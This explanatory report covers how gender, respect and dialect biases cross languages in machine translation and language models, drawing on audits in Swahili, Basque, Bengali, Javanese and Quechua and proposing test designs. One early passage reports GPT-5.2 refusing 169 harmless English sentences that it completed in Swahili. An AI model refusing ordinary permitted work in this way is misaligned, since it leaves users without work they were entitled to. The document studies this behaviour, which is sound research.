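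Each model produced stereotypes at almost the same rate in both languages. GPT-5.2 did so in 43.4% of its English completions and 44.8% of its Swahili ones, and Gemini in 37.9% and 38.0%. But the content often differed. Gemini completed the sentence about a successful woman with "she was bossy or difficult" in English, and in Swahili with a phrase meaning that perhaps she got lucky or had help. If the model had simply carried its English associations into Swahili, the two answers should have been closer.

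The largest change was in GPT-5.2's completions about race, where the stereotype rate rose from 39.2% in English to 51.2% in Swahili. GPT-5.2 also refused to complete 169 of the English sentences, 104 of them about race, but none of the Swahili ones. These refusals probably lowered the English rate. The reported statistics imply about 600 sentences about race in each language. If the judge counted every refusal as free of stereotypes, GPT-5.2 produced stereotypes in about 235 of the 496 English sentences it completed, or 47%. The remaining difference of about 4 points could easily be due to chance.

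On that reading, the problem is more that a safeguard trained mostly in English did not carry over to Swahili than that a stereotype did. Zhang and colleagues point out that the refused sentences were harmless in themselves, so the refusals were poorly targeted in English too.

The study also relied on Google Translate for its Swahili sentences, and native speakers found errors throughout, including an invented word for "Sikh". Zhang and colleagues argue that stilted, English-like Swahili would make the two languages look more alike, so the true differences may be larger than those measured. That is possible, but badly translated sentences can also lead a model to complete them strangely.

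Another concern is that the AI judge was less accurate in Swahili (82%) than in English (90%) on a separate dataset about stress. A native speaker checked 200 of its decisions about whether two completions meant the same thing and agreed with 95% of them, but the study reports no such check of its decisions about stereotypes. The study also didn't test a version of either model trained without English, so it can't show what transfer contributed.

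### The same stereotypes in 30 languages

*EuroGEST* seems to point the other way, since the strongest gender stereotypes were the same in English and 29 other European languages. Rowe and colleagues compared how probable a model found the masculine and feminine versions of a sentence. In Slovak, for example, "I am emotional" is *Som emotívny* for a man and *Som emotívna* for a woman. Their overall score is

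stereotype rate = masculine preference on "male" sentences / masculine preference on "female" sentences

A model that prefers the masculine equally everywhere scores 1, so a masculine default doesn't count as a stereotype.

The agreement between languages could come from English influence, shared culture, or the test itself, for which Rowe and colleagues translated 3,565 English sentences with Google Translate. Translation limits which stereotypes the test can find, but it doesn't explain why models preferred the masculine for sentences about leadership, since each sentence came in both masculine and feminine versions.

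If Europeans share these stereotypes, a model could learn them separately from each language. Nie and colleagues' monolingual models became biased without training on a second language, although German web text includes many translations from English. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) found that models' stereotypes about people from particular regions often differed between English and other languages, while gender stereotypes differed less. If models just reused English associations in every language, both kinds of stereotype should have been similar across languages. The difference suggests that shared culture explains at least some of the agreement on gender.

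Transfer could still strengthen a stereotype that already exists in the local text. Running the *EuroGEST* sentences through models that were each trained on only one language would help measure this effect.

Stereotypes about communities vary more across languages. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025) had models write debate arguments. In English, 85.5% of Llama 3's stereotypes about women's rights were about Arabs, while in Hindi, 70.6% were about Indians. The Hindi stereotype could still come from English text, which also contains stereotypes about India, even though it isn't a word-for-word copy of the English one.

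Translated tests can also include stereotypes that are not common where the target language is spoken. For *MBBQ*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) translated BBQ into Dutch, Spanish and Turkish, and asked native speakers which stereotypes people in their own society held. All 25 question templates about sexual orientation passed this check for Dutch and Spanish, but only 6 did for Turkish. To compare the models fairly, Neplenbroek and colleagues kept only the stereotypes common to all four languages, including English. The 19 templates that failed for Turkish may be more useful for testing whether stereotypes are imported, because a model that applies one of those stereotypes in Turkish is less likely to have learned it from Turkish writers.

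Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, avoided translated test items. This November 2026 audit used 12,000 Reddit posts written in English, Spanish, French or German, and translated only the search terms. Six models chose between two versions of each post, such as one with a male engineer and one with a female engineer, ten times per post. The score is

imbalance = 2 × |stereotyped choices − 5| / 10

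A model that chooses the stereotyped version seven times out of ten scores 0.4, and so does a model that chooses it three times out of ten. The score therefore measures how consistently a model chose one version, but not whether that version was the stereotyped one. Random choices would average about 0.25.

The averages were 0.250 for English, 0.284 for French, 0.315 for Spanish and 0.319 for German, and religion scored higher than race or gender for every model in every language. But posts from Australian and Canadian communities, which share a language, averaged 0.279 and 0.220, a gap almost as large as the one between English and German. Sun cautions that the posts also differed in topic and wording, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language or country. The models are also older, such as GPT-4o, and none of the languages is low-resource. For a translation team, the audit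 is mainly useful as an example of how to collect test material from local writing.

### A minimal test for a translation team

A team with its own sentence pairs can run the missing comparison on a small scale by training one system with a parent model and one without. If the budget allows, it can add a third system with a different parent. The sentence pairs, vocabulary and settings stay the same throughout. The team trains each system at least three times, because Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that bias varied substantially between training runs even when accuracy was stable.

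To test translation from Bengali into English, the team can use sentences that vary the occupation and leave the gender open. To test translation into Bengali, it can reuse Ghosh and Caliskan's paired sentences about men and women, and check whether only the man gets the respectful pronoun. Bengali speakers should write or check the sentences, and separate the stereotypes that people hold locally from those they know only from abroad. A Basque team could start from the two datasets by Murillo and colleagues, which cover translation from and into Basque.

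The team also needs control sentences that test skill without involving a stereotype. Neplenbroek and colleagues made theirs by replacing the groups in each question with two first names of the same gender. For a translation system, the controls could be sentences whose context makes the right pronoun clear. If the system without transfer fails on those, the team can learn little about bias from its other results.

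Because both systems translate the same sentences, the team can count the individual changes. Suppose it has 200 pairs about men and women, and the system without transfer gives only the man the respectful pronoun in 20 of them. With transfer, this happens in 30 more pairs but stops happening in 12, so the total rises to 38. The net change is 18 pairs, and its margin of error is roughly

2 × √(30 + 12) ≈ 13 pairs

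If the sentences are varied enough, the increase is therefore probably not due to chance, at least for these two training runs. Whether it is an imported stereotype depends on the remaining conditions, including whether Bengali writers make the same distinction.

The pattern of changes can then narrow down the cause:

| Change after adding transfer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the foreign stereotypes get stronger | Transfer imported them |
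| Local and foreign stereotypes both get stronger | The system has become better at learning associations of any kind |
| Results on the control sentences get worse too | Translation errors cause some of the change |
| The change appears with only one parent | That parent's data is a likely source |

To rule out local usage entirely, a team could plant an association that no community holds. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) similarly added invented facts to the training text of bilingual models to see whether they crossed between languages. A translation team could invent an occupation, always refer to its members as "she" in the parent's data, and include the occupation in its own sentence pairs without indicating gender. If the final system then tends to use "she" for that occupation and the system without transfer doesn't, the tendency must have come from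 the parent. This would show that transfer can import an association, but not how many real stereotypes it imports.

Teams that start from a general language model can't build a version without transfer, since they would have to repeat the original training. They can still vary how much English text they use when adapting the model to a low-resource language, while keeping the text in that language the same. This measures the effect of the added English, but not of what the model learned in its original training.

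## Auditing how a system assigns gender

A team that can't train a second system without transfer can still audit the one it has. The team translates many sentences that leave a person's gender open, counts the masculine and feminine forms in the output, and compares the counts with figures from the community that speaks the source language. The results show which people the system translates as male or female but not whether transfer was the cause, although some patterns suggest an imported stereotype more strongly than others.

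In *Overview of the Shared Task on Machine Translation Gender Bias Evaluation*, Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues (2024) point out that translating a doctor of unknown gender as a man once does not show that a system is biased, but doing so consistently does. If another word in the sentence identifies the doctor as a woman, the same translation is wrong. The best-known test covers this second case, which is easier to score.

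### Why WinoMT doesn't suit genderless languages

That test is WinoMT, which researchers also used in the earlier comparison of shared and separate systems. Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, built it from two collections of English sentences such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation". "Her" refers to the doctor, so a correct Spanish translation needs the feminine *doctora*. About half the workers fit the gender stereotype for their job, according to United States labour statistics.

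To score a system, a tester translates the sentences, runs a program that matches each English occupation to its translation, and reads the gender from the article or the word's ending. Native speakers labelled 100 translations for each system and language. They agreed with the program 87% of the time on average, and with each other 90% of the time.

In 2019, Stanovsky and colleagues tested Google Translate on English sentences in which a pronoun showed a worker's gender. The Spanish translations gave the worker the right gender 53.1% of the time. That rose to 63.5% when the researchers called the women "pretty" and the men "handsome", even though the pronoun already showed the gender. The system was relying partly on which words usually occur together.

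This design needs a gendered pronoun, which Basque lacks. The doctor sentence is the same in Basque whether the English has "her" or "him", so the clue is lost and neither *doctor* nor *doctora* is wrong. When Murillo and colleagues adapted WinoMT's 3,888 English sentences to Basque and removed duplicates, 1,827 remained. The English sentences don't help test translation into Basque either, because most Basque occupation words have only one form and the output contains no gender to label.

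Corral and Saralegi (2022), in *Gender Bias Mitigation for NMT Involving Genderless Languages*, used names and words like "mother" as clues instead. A Basque sentence meaning "Mikel wants to be a nurse" should produce the Spanish *enfermero*, because Mikel is a man's name. On 3,120 such sentences, their basic system used the wrong gender for 0.8% of the men and 47.3% of the women. They had trained it on 1.77 million Basque–Spanish sentence pairs, with no parent model and no English, which shows that a system can acquire a strong masculine default without any transfer.

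### Writing sentences that leave gender open

An auditor first decides which direction of translation to test. A system translating from a genderless language into English or Spanish usually has to assign a gender, so the auditor can count how often it assigns each one. To test translation into a genderless language, the auditor translates two versions of a sentence, one about a man and one about a woman, and checks whether the quality or level of respect differs.

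Native speakers should write the sentences or at least correct them. Murillo and colleagues first made a glossary of 78 occupations because some English job titles had no Basque equivalent. They had GPT-4o draft the translations, then corrected unnatural or illogical sentences by hand and replaced foreign details such as emergency numbers and currencies.

The choice of occupations also affects the result. In *GENDEROUS*, Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025) translated English sentences about 30 occupations into Greek, German, Spanish and Dutch. In the United States, ten of these occupations are mostly female, ten are mostly male and ten are mixed. A system that used feminine forms for the mostly female occupations and masculine forms for all the others would produce 67% masculine translations. A different mix of occupations would change that percentage, so testers should report results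 by occupation as well as overall.

Lists based on American jobs, like this one and the one Ghosh and Caliskan used for Bengali, are also poorly suited to finding imported stereotypes, since many of the jobs may fit the same stereotype locally and in the United States. The most informative occupations are those whose stereotypes differ between the two countries, such as market trading in the earlier invented example. None of the audits described here chose occupations that way.

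Some words have a fixed grammatical gender or only one form. The Spanish *persona* (person) is feminine even when it refers to a man, so "I am a wealthy person" becomes *soy una persona rica* for everyone, and a careless auditor would count the speaker as a woman. *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* (Tan, Hansanti and colleagues, 2025) excludes such sentences from its gender test. Stanovsky and colleagues give an example of the opposite problem, *sastre* (tailor), a Spanish noun with no feminine form.

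Many audits use simple templates, which make occupations easy to compare but don't resemble ordinary writing. In *Gender bias in MT from Basque into Spanish*, Ceberio, Elejalde and colleagues (2026) tested Elia, a Basque translation service, on passages from literature, science and journalism. Elia still mostly chose masculine forms when the Basque didn't specify gender. Audits can also cover more than occupations. Oprea (2025), in *Gender Resolution in Google Translate and ChatGPT*, included adjectives and words that suggest prestige, and *EuroGEST* covers traits such as empathy and strength.

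### Labelling the translations

Testers should label each translation as masculine, feminine, neutral or wrong, using "wrong" for ordinary translation errors. In *GENDEROUS*, for example, systems often translated the adjective "stable" in "the stable assistant" as a stable for horses.

A language model can speed up the labelling, but its accuracy varies between languages. Murillo and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to find the occupation and its article in each translation. In 100 sentences they checked by hand, it found the occupations with 95.5% accuracy. Hackenbuchner and colleagues labelled all their translations themselves and compared their labels with GPT-4o's. They used a measure on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. For Greek, agreement ranged from 0.85 on DeepL's translations down to 0.36 on those of EuroLLM, a smaller open model.

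For Dutch, agreement averaged only 0.14. Most Dutch occupation words can refer to people of any gender, but GPT-4o labelled most of the translations as masculine. An audit that relied on these labels would have reported a masculine default in Dutch that was mostly labelling error. Low-resource languages may have similar undocumented problems, so native speakers should check a sample of the labels in every language.

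Testers can also do without the labels and check whether each translation is closer to a masculine or a feminine reference, as in the earlier test of bridge languages. Tan and colleagues did this with the *No Language Left Behind* model (NLLB), translating from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. On chrF, a simpler version of chrF++, the translations scored 12.2 points higher on average against the masculine references than against the feminine ones.

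Combining such results into one number can hide the gender difference. Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues organised a public competition based on Multilingual HolisticBias, a collection of sentences about people from many social groups. They ranked systems by

score = 20 × average meaning score / (1 + difference in chrF between genders)

Here chrF runs from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100, so a large gender difference of 0.1 lowers the score by only 9%. One version of NLLB scored higher for Spanish (82.4) than for Thai (73.8), although its average chrF differed between genders by 0.107 for Spanish and only 0.002 for Thai. The ranking mostly reflects general translation quality. The gender differences are more useful, especially because the competition included languages that most gender tests leave out. For translation between English and Marathi, the same model scored 0.054 higher on the masculine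 versions, and it scored 0.042 higher for Urdu.

### ChatGPT in six languages in 2023

Ghosh and Caliskan had ChatGPT translate into English 50 Bengali sentences of the form "that person is a doctor", each with a different occupation, and repeated the test in new sessions on ten days. ChatGPT always used "he" for 29 occupations, including doctor and engineer, and always used "she" for 11, including nurse and hairdresser. For six others, such as lawyer, it wrote "he/she". For the remaining four, it switched pronouns during the first three days and then settled on one.

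With the help of native speakers, they ran the same test once in each of five other languages:

| Into English from | "He" | "She" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 29 | 11 | 6 |
| Farsi | 39 | 8 | 3 |
| Malay | 38 | 10 | 2 |
| Tagalog | 39 | 9 | 2 |
| Thai | 35 | 13 | 2 |
| Turkish | 39 | 8 | 3 |

A significance test can check whether the Bengali result might be chance. If ChatGPT were equally likely to pick either pronoun for each of the 40 occupations that always got the same one, about 20 would get "he", with a margin of

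2 × √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 6

The actual figure of 29 lies outside that range. The ten days repeat the same 40 choices, so they do not count as 400 separate translations. The test rules out only an even split. An excess of "he" would be unsurprising if men held most of the jobs in 29 of these occupations in Bengal, but Ghosh and Caliskan had no local figures to check this.

They also tested whether an action could change the pronoun. They combined eight actions with eight occupations in sentences about someone who gets up, does the action and goes to work. When the person cooked, cleaned or read, ChatGPT wrote "she" for every occupation. With the other actions, the pronoun depended on the occupation. For example, ChatGPT used "she" for a doctor who made breakfast but "he" for a doctor who brushed their teeth. A masculine default can't produce that pattern, so this is clearer evidence of a stereotype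 than the occupation counts, though it doesn't show that the stereotype came from English.

The influence of other words varies. When Farkas and Németh added adjectives to Hungarian sentences about occupations, the occupation affected the English pronoun more than the adjective did. Hackenbuchner and colleagues found the same in translations from English. Testers may therefore find little if they vary only adjectives, but they will miss effects like that of cooking if they vary only the occupation.

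An older audit shows that a result for one genderless language may not apply to another. *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2018) used Google Translate to translate sentences about jobs from 12 languages into English. For service jobs, neutral pronouns significantly outnumbered feminine ones in translations from Bengali, Turkish, Yoruba and Basque, but not in those from Finnish, Hungarian, Malay or Swahili.

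Both audits describe systems that their developers have long since replaced. The Basque audit is more recent and includes GPT-5, but that model has also had successors.

### Basque translations and local employment

Murillo and colleagues translated their 1,827 Basque sentences into Spanish with 15 systems, and into French with 14 of them. The systems included general language models, open translation models and commercial or public translation services. The researchers then compared the share of feminine translations for each occupation with July 2025 figures from Lanbide, the Basque public employment service. Every system favoured masculine forms in both languages.

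They measured the match with a correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Latxa, which appears in the table in two sizes, is Meta's Llama 3.1 adapted to Basque.

| System | Into Spanish | Into French |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.158 |
| Latxa 8B | 0.270 | 0.311 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.215 | 0.254 |
| Latxa 70B | 0.409 | 0.352 |
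| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.191 | 0.166 |
| Google Translate | 0.390 | 0.359 |
| NLLB 3.3B | 0.440 | 0.430 |
| GPT-5 | 0.487 | 0.424 |

Even the highest correlation, GPT-5's 0.487, means that local employment accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between occupations (0.487² ≈ 0.24). A high correlation also wouldn't rule out a masculine default. Suppose a system used feminine forms at one-fifth of women's share of local workers in each job. Its correlation would be 1, but it would use masculine forms in 82% of translations about a job in which 90% of workers are women.

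### Reading a GRAPE score

To measure the size of the imbalance, Murillo and colleagues used GRAPE, a score introduced by Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025), in *Assumed Identities*. For masculine forms it is

GRAPE = (share of masculine translations − share of men in the job) / share of men in the job

A score of 0 means that the translations match the workforce, and 1 means that masculine forms appear twice as often as the workforce would predict. Among Basque housekeepers, 96.5% are women, so the share of men is 0.035. The published score for Spanish is 23.4, which gives

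share of masculine translations = (23.4 + 1) × 0.035 ≈ 0.85

Across the systems, about 85% of the translations made the housekeeper a man. The same calculation works for the other occupations that Murillo and colleagues list:

| Occupation | Women in the job | GRAPE, into Spanish | Implied masculine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housekeeper | 96.5% | 23.4 | 85% |
| Tailor | 92.7% | 12.4 | 98% |
| Receptionist | 89.3% | 7.7 | 93% |
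| Cashier | 86.8% | 6.9 | 104% |
| Hairdresser | 86.2% | 5.9 | 95% |

The published score of 6.9 for cashiers is impossible under the formula. Men hold 13.2% of cashier jobs, so a system that always used the masculine would score (1 − 0.132) / 0.132, or about 6.6, and rounding can't explain the difference. The French score of 6.6 does fit the formula, and implies that the system translated practically every cashier as a man.

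Housekeepers have by far the highest score in the table but the lowest share of masculine translations. The maximum possible score depends on the occupation's workforce. A system that always used the masculine would score 27.6 for housekeepers and 6.2 for hairdressers, despite treating both the same way. GRAPE is useful for comparing systems on one occupation, but to compare occupations, a tester should also report the percentages. These need care too, since the 98% for tailors may partly reflect the lack of a feminine form of *sastre*.

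### Translating into Basque

To test translation into Basque, Murillo and colleagues made masculine and feminine versions of 363 Spanish sentences and 155 English ones from an existing translation test. They changed names as well as grammar, so that Cristina might become Cristian, and adapted the Basque reference translations to match. They then compared how well the two versions were translated, using two automatic quality scores.

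Testing 15 systems with two source languages and two scores gave 60 comparisons. Five were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about three. The five also did not all favor the same gender. Google Translate and the Basque service Batua did better on masculine sentences from Spanish, while Claude Sonnet 4 and NLLB did better on feminine sentences from English.

The most consistent effect involved the masculine plurals that Spanish uses for mixed groups, such as *los parisinos* for the people of Paris. In sentences like these, three systems favoured the masculine version more than elsewhere. The feminine *las parisinas* is probably rarer in their training data. The scores measure how closely a translation matches a reference, so they could miss a difference in the level of respect like the one ChatGPT added in Bengali.

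### A masculine default with some feminine exceptions

A masculine default explains why Basque housekeepers are translated as men better than an imported stereotype does. English text also associates housekeeping with women, so a system that applied English stereotypes would have used feminine forms. Spanish and French both use the masculine for people of unknown gender, and a system can learn this default from Spanish or French text alone. Corral and Saralegi's system probably did. Replacing an English parent model would be unlikely to remove the default.

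Nurses are the main exception. Several systems translated them mostly as women, and in Spanish the feminine share was 18% higher than expected from the local workforce. That looks like a stereotype, and the somewhat lower masculine share for housekeepers may be a weaker sign of one.

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues found a similar mixture when they translated 9,805 English texts into Greek and French. The texts covered 436 groups of occupations and left gender open. For some of the occupations, the researchers also had ratings from 1975 of how masculine or feminine people considered them. Their GRAPE scores for Greek correspond to these shares of masculine translations, leaving out those with no clear gender:

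| System, English into Greek | "Masculine" jobs | Neutral jobs | "Feminine" jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 99.5% | 99.5% | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98.5% | 97.5% | 48% |
| NLLB 1.3B | 87.5% | 86% | 57% |

The figure for neutral jobs is almost the same as for masculine jobs, which indicates a masculine default, since stereotypes alone would put it near the middle. The lower figure for feminine jobs indicates a stereotype on top of that default, which alone would give about the same figure in all three columns. *GENDEROUS* found a similar pattern in Greek translations, which averaged 72% masculine. Systems used the masculine for nearly all the men's and mixed jobs, and its use varied much only for the women's jobs.

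The stereotype may not have come through transfer. Most systems in *Assumed Identities* assigned gender similarly in Greek and French, but the two societies may share the same attitudes, as with *EuroGEST*. Both studies used English as the source language, so even a system trained only on English–Greek pairs would have learned from English text.

Comparing Llama with Latxa comes closest to testing transfer, because it shows the same models before and after training on more Basque text. The correlation with Basque employment rose at both model sizes and for both target languages. With 78 occupations, a correlation of 0.4 has a margin of error of about ±0.2, so no single increase is conclusive, but it is encouraging that all of them went in the same direction.

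Latxa may have learned local associations, or it may understand Basque job titles better and apply the associations that Llama already had. A tester could check this by recalculating the correlations for only the occupations that both models translated correctly. If the gap between the models disappeared, better vocabulary would explain it. If the gap remained, the tester could then compare the models on jobs where the Basque and American workforces differ in gender makeup.

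## Auditing politeness, dialect and portrayals of communities

Gender is comparatively easy to audit because a tester can count thousands of pronouns and word endings. A gender test would miss other errors, such as using too informal a form for a teacher, replacing a regional word with the standard one, or calling a community by a name it doesn't use.

There is much less evidence on politeness, dialect and portrayals of communities than on gender. The Basque gender audit used 1,827 sentences, while a study that found stereotypes about Quechua speakers gives four examples. The warnings about Levantine Arabic and Western Armenian are not backed by measurements. There is more research on respect, but much of it tests how models write or understand text, not how they translate into a language that marks respect.

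### Respect in Bengali

In 2023, Ghosh and Caliskan tested ChatGPT on ten pairs of English sentences, and in every pair its Bengali translation used the respectful pronoun *teeni* for the man and an ordinary one for the woman. Each translation is correct Bengali by itself, so an auditor has to compare the two to find the error. A faithful translation would use the same level of respect for both.

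A program that searches only for *teeni* would miss sentences that use other respectful pronouns, such as *uuni* and *ini*, which Ghosh and Chatterjee also list. Verbs can also show respect, as in *korechen*, the respectful form of *koreche* ("has done"). A tester should check the verb as well as the pronoun, because writers often don't observe the small spelling difference between the respectful and ordinary words for "his" or "her". In "that person is a doctor", however, the Bengali has no verb, so only the pronoun shows the level of respect.

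Whether ChatGPT imported its preference for men depends partly on whether Bengali writers share it. Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*, examined the opening paragraphs of about 10,500 Bengali Wikipedia articles, nearly all about people. Their figures imply that 88% of the articles about men and 85% of those about women used respectful forms. If ChatGPT had followed these rates, the number of pairs in which only the man got the respectful pronoun would have been about

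10 × 0.88 × 0.15 ≈ 1.3

It happened in all ten. Bengali Wikipedia leans the same way, but far too slightly to explain ChatGPT's choices. Wikipedia is an imperfect reference, since its articles describe notable people and the test sentences describe unnamed workers. The gap was wider in Hindi Wikipedia, at 82% for men and 68% for women, so a Hindi system that favoured men might only reflect how Hindi writers write.

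Mukherjee and colleagues also ran a test that bears on what English contributes. They gave six models a description of a person, including details such as age and fame, and asked for a paragraph in Bengali or Hindi. Each model also wrote a paragraph in English and then translated it. These are the percentages of paragraphs with respectful forms when the prompt included a name:

| Model | Bengali, written directly | Bengali, translated | Hindi, written directly | Hindi, translated |
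|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 48.8 | 61.2 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.6 | 49.8 | 79.8 | 37.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 27.3 | 46.5 | 72.9 | 49.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.8 | 35.2 | 17.9 | 28.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.0 | 63.2 | 92.9 | 64.0 |
| Krutrim-2 | 97.3 | 53.3 | 70.6 | 35.1 |

Five of the six models used respectful forms less often when they translated than when they wrote directly, in both languages. Overall, 86.6% of the Bengali Wikipedia articles used such forms, so GPT-4o was much closer to local usage when it wrote in Bengali than when it translated. When translating, the model has to infer whether to show respect from what the English paragraph says about the person, and it often used the ordinary form.

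The test has weaknesses. The translated paragraphs differed in content from those written directly. When the prompts gave no name, GPT-4o's use of respectful forms in Bengali fell just as sharply, but Gemma's rose from 15% to 87%. GPT-4o also labelled all the paragraphs. In a check on 100 Bengali articles, it agreed with native speakers 85% of the time, and most of its errors were respectful forms it overlooked. That error rate is too low to explain a drop of 36 points unless GPT-4o was much worse at labelling translated text.

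Losing respectful forms across the board isn't a stereotype, so a tester also needs to check whether some groups lose them more often than others. GPT-4o's translations into Bengali did not favour men once the analysis accounted for age, fame and other traits. The preference for men that ChatGPT showed in 2023 may have disappeared, or it may occur only in short sentences that mention nothing but a job. Bengali Wikipedia uses respectful forms more readily for people from the local culture, but four of the six models used them more readily for foreigners when translating into Bengali, as did five of the six in Hindi. The study gives no margins of error for these results, but they are worth following up because the models depart from local usage in favour of outsiders.

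Only people who speak the language can judge which level of politeness suits a person, and they sometimes disagree. The Bengali speakers in the study agreed 98% of the time on which form an article used, but their agreement score was only 0.60 when they said which form they would choose themselves.

### Honorifics in other languages

Software can handle part of the checking. In a test of Korean in-car assistants, *LoCar* (2026) found that AI judges' agreement with people about politeness levels rose from 0.69 to 0.94 when a simple program checked the word endings first. Without the program, the judges often confused two polite styles with similar endings. A similar program could identify the politeness form of Bengali verbs, but a Bengali speaker would still have to decide whether the form fits the situation.

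More training data alone does not solve the problem. Japanese has plenty of text, yet *JP-TL-Bench* (2026) reports that systems translating from English often sound too casual or misuse honorifics, because the English lacks the information they need.

Javanese marks respect mainly through vocabulary. The word for "me" is *kula* in Krama, the formal register used with parents, bosses and some strangers, and *aku* in Ngoko, the casual register used with friends. For *LoraxBench* (Aji and Cohn, 2025), professional translators put the same Indonesian sentences into both registers, and the two versions scored only 8 BLEU against each other. A flawless casual translation could therefore score badly against a formal reference. Japanese tests can have the same problem. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) found that all the Japanese references in a multilingual benchmark were in a polite register.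 A tester needs a reference for each register, or a reviewer who can accept more than one.

Aji and Cohn found that every model they tested handled formal Javanese worse than casual Javanese on every task. They suggest that formal Javanese appears less often in the models' training text. The models showed no consistent difference between registers in Sundanese and Madurese, whose speakers use the formal register more often online. The translation task was only into Indonesian, so it measured whether models understood each register, not whether they could choose the right one.

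Farhansyah, Darmawan and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Understand Honorific Systems in Javanese?*, tested models on translating between Indonesian and specific Javanese honorific levels, and on conversations in which the speakers' social roles determined the right level. The models struggled with most levels and favoured certain ones. A user might then get a grammatical letter to a teacher that sounds rude, or one that changes level halfway through. *Polite on the Surface, Broken in Practice* (2026), on Bengali text generation, argues that text in such languages is usable only if its register stays consistent. Tests should therefore include whole letters and conversations as well as single sentences.

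### Stereotyped additions about Quechua speakers

Some translations add details that aren't in the source, and these details can portray the people who speak the language in a particular way. Court and Elsner (2024) noticed this while testing how well general language models translate Southern Quechua, an Indigenous language of the Andes, into Spanish for *Shortcomings of LLMs for Low-Resource Translation*. They gave 50 sentences from one author's language lessons to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 8B. Some prompts contained only the sentence, while others added dictionary entries, grammar notes or example translations.

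They give four examples of stereotypes, here in English:

| Model | Quechua sentence | Spanish output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | She made a pudding that her sister bought at the market | The sun shines on our land, warms us and gives us life |
| GPT-3.5, with grammar notes | They will read the thick medical book that their teacher brought | The doctors from the community taught us how to use medicinal plants |
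| GPT-4o | You have to visit your parents and take them for a walk | You must honour your parents, guide them on their path |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | I want to drink | I want to drink chicha |

Court and Elsner describe two patterns: flowery language about tradition and nature, and the addition of Andean customs and products to otherwise faithful translations. Only the last example clearly fits the second pattern, because Gemini translated the whole sentence correctly and added chicha, a traditional Andean drink. The sentence about the sun has nothing to do with the pudding. In the medical example, the Quechua contains the Spanish word *medicina* and a word for "teacher" built on the verb "to teach". GPT-3.5 may have recognised those two pieces and invented the community and its plants to connect them.

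Court and Elsner don't report how often stereotypes occurred, but they write that stereotypes were most apparent with GPT-3.5 and with prompts that contained only the sentence, and less frequent with better models and more informative prompts. Given only the sentence, GPT-3.5 mistranslated 45 of the 50 sentences completely or almost completely, compared with 4 for GPT-4o. Dictionary help reduced GPT-3.5's total to 11. The stereotypes therefore seem to appear mostly when a model can't interpret the source and generates plausible text instead. Newer models probably do this less in Quechua, but they may still do it in languages they handle as poorly as GPT-3.5 handled Quechua.

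It is also unclear where the associations came from. The prompts identified the source language as Quechua, which could have been enough to trigger outsiders' ideas of Andean life. But Gemini could also have learned the link from Quechua writers, who may often mention chicha when they write about drinking. To separate these explanations, a tester could first translate the same 50 sentences into Spanish from several other languages. If chicha appeared only when the source was Quechua, the language would have triggered it. The tester could then check how often Quechua texts mention chicha near the verb "drink".

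A reader who knows only Spanish can't catch these errors, because even the complete mistranslations were in fluent Spanish. Neither author is a native speaker of Quechua or Spanish, though one was studying both. A native speaker of both languages checked the original sentences and the reference translations. A fuller audit would have a bilingual reviewer mark every detail that has no basis in the source, then ask Quechua speakers whether the marked details together form a stereotype. It should count additions to correct translations separately from complete mistranslations, since better vocabulary may fix the mistranslations but not the additions.

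### Standard languages and dialects

Transfer from a closely related language can also pull a dialect towards a written standard. Levantine Arabic, spoken in Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine, has far less written text than Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in news and education. In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Cross-Linguistic Transfer*, Boujkian (2025) took a model for the standard variety and trained it further on part of a set of 5,000 Levantine–English sentence pairs, keeping some for testing. The new model accurately translated a long Levantine sentence that the original model had translated poorly.

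Boujkian warns that this method risks favouring the standard over local usage. In one of the study's examples, the Levantine sentence uses *kombyuter* for "computer" and the standard one uses *hasub*. If a system always wrote *hasub* in Levantine text, the result would be easy to understand and would pass a test of meaning, but it might sound as formal as a news bulletin. A faithful translation should keep the variety its readers use, and people from the region have to judge whether it does.

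The study didn't measure this effect. All its systems translate into English, where a bias towards the standard dialect would instead show up as worse translations of sentences with many local words. A tester could check for that by having speakers from several cities write the same message in their own way and comparing the English translations.

For translation into Levantine, a tester could list words that differ between the two varieties and calculate

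standard share = standard forms / (standard forms + local forms)

Levantine writers also use standard words, so the target is their rate of use rather than zero. If a system chooses the standard form 60% of the time for the words on the list, and local writers do so 20% of the time in similar messages, the system exceeds local usage by 40 percentage points. Comparing the system with one trained without the standard-Arabic parent would show how much of that difference comes from transfer.

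Developers of a Western Armenian translation system have to decide whose conventions to follow. Boujkian started from a model for Eastern Armenian, the variety of the Republic of Armenia. The two varieties differ in grammar and spelling, and write "Canada" with different letters. Boujkian warns that a system may favour particular spellings because the available Western Armenian text mostly comes from diaspora communities. Diaspora text is reasonable data for a language whose speakers mostly live in the diaspora, but readers in Beirut and Los Angeles may not accept the same spellings, so reviewers from one community can't speak for all of them.

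The software that collects training text can narrow it further. For *One Country, 700+ Languages* (2022), speakers from western, central and eastern Java translated 29 simple sentences into their own dialects and different styles. Language-identification programs were generally better at recognising casual Javanese in the central dialect, or formal Javanese, because they were trained on Javanese Wikipedia, which uses those forms. A developer who relied on such a program to find Javanese web pages would discard more text in the other dialects, leaving the translation system with fewer examples of them.

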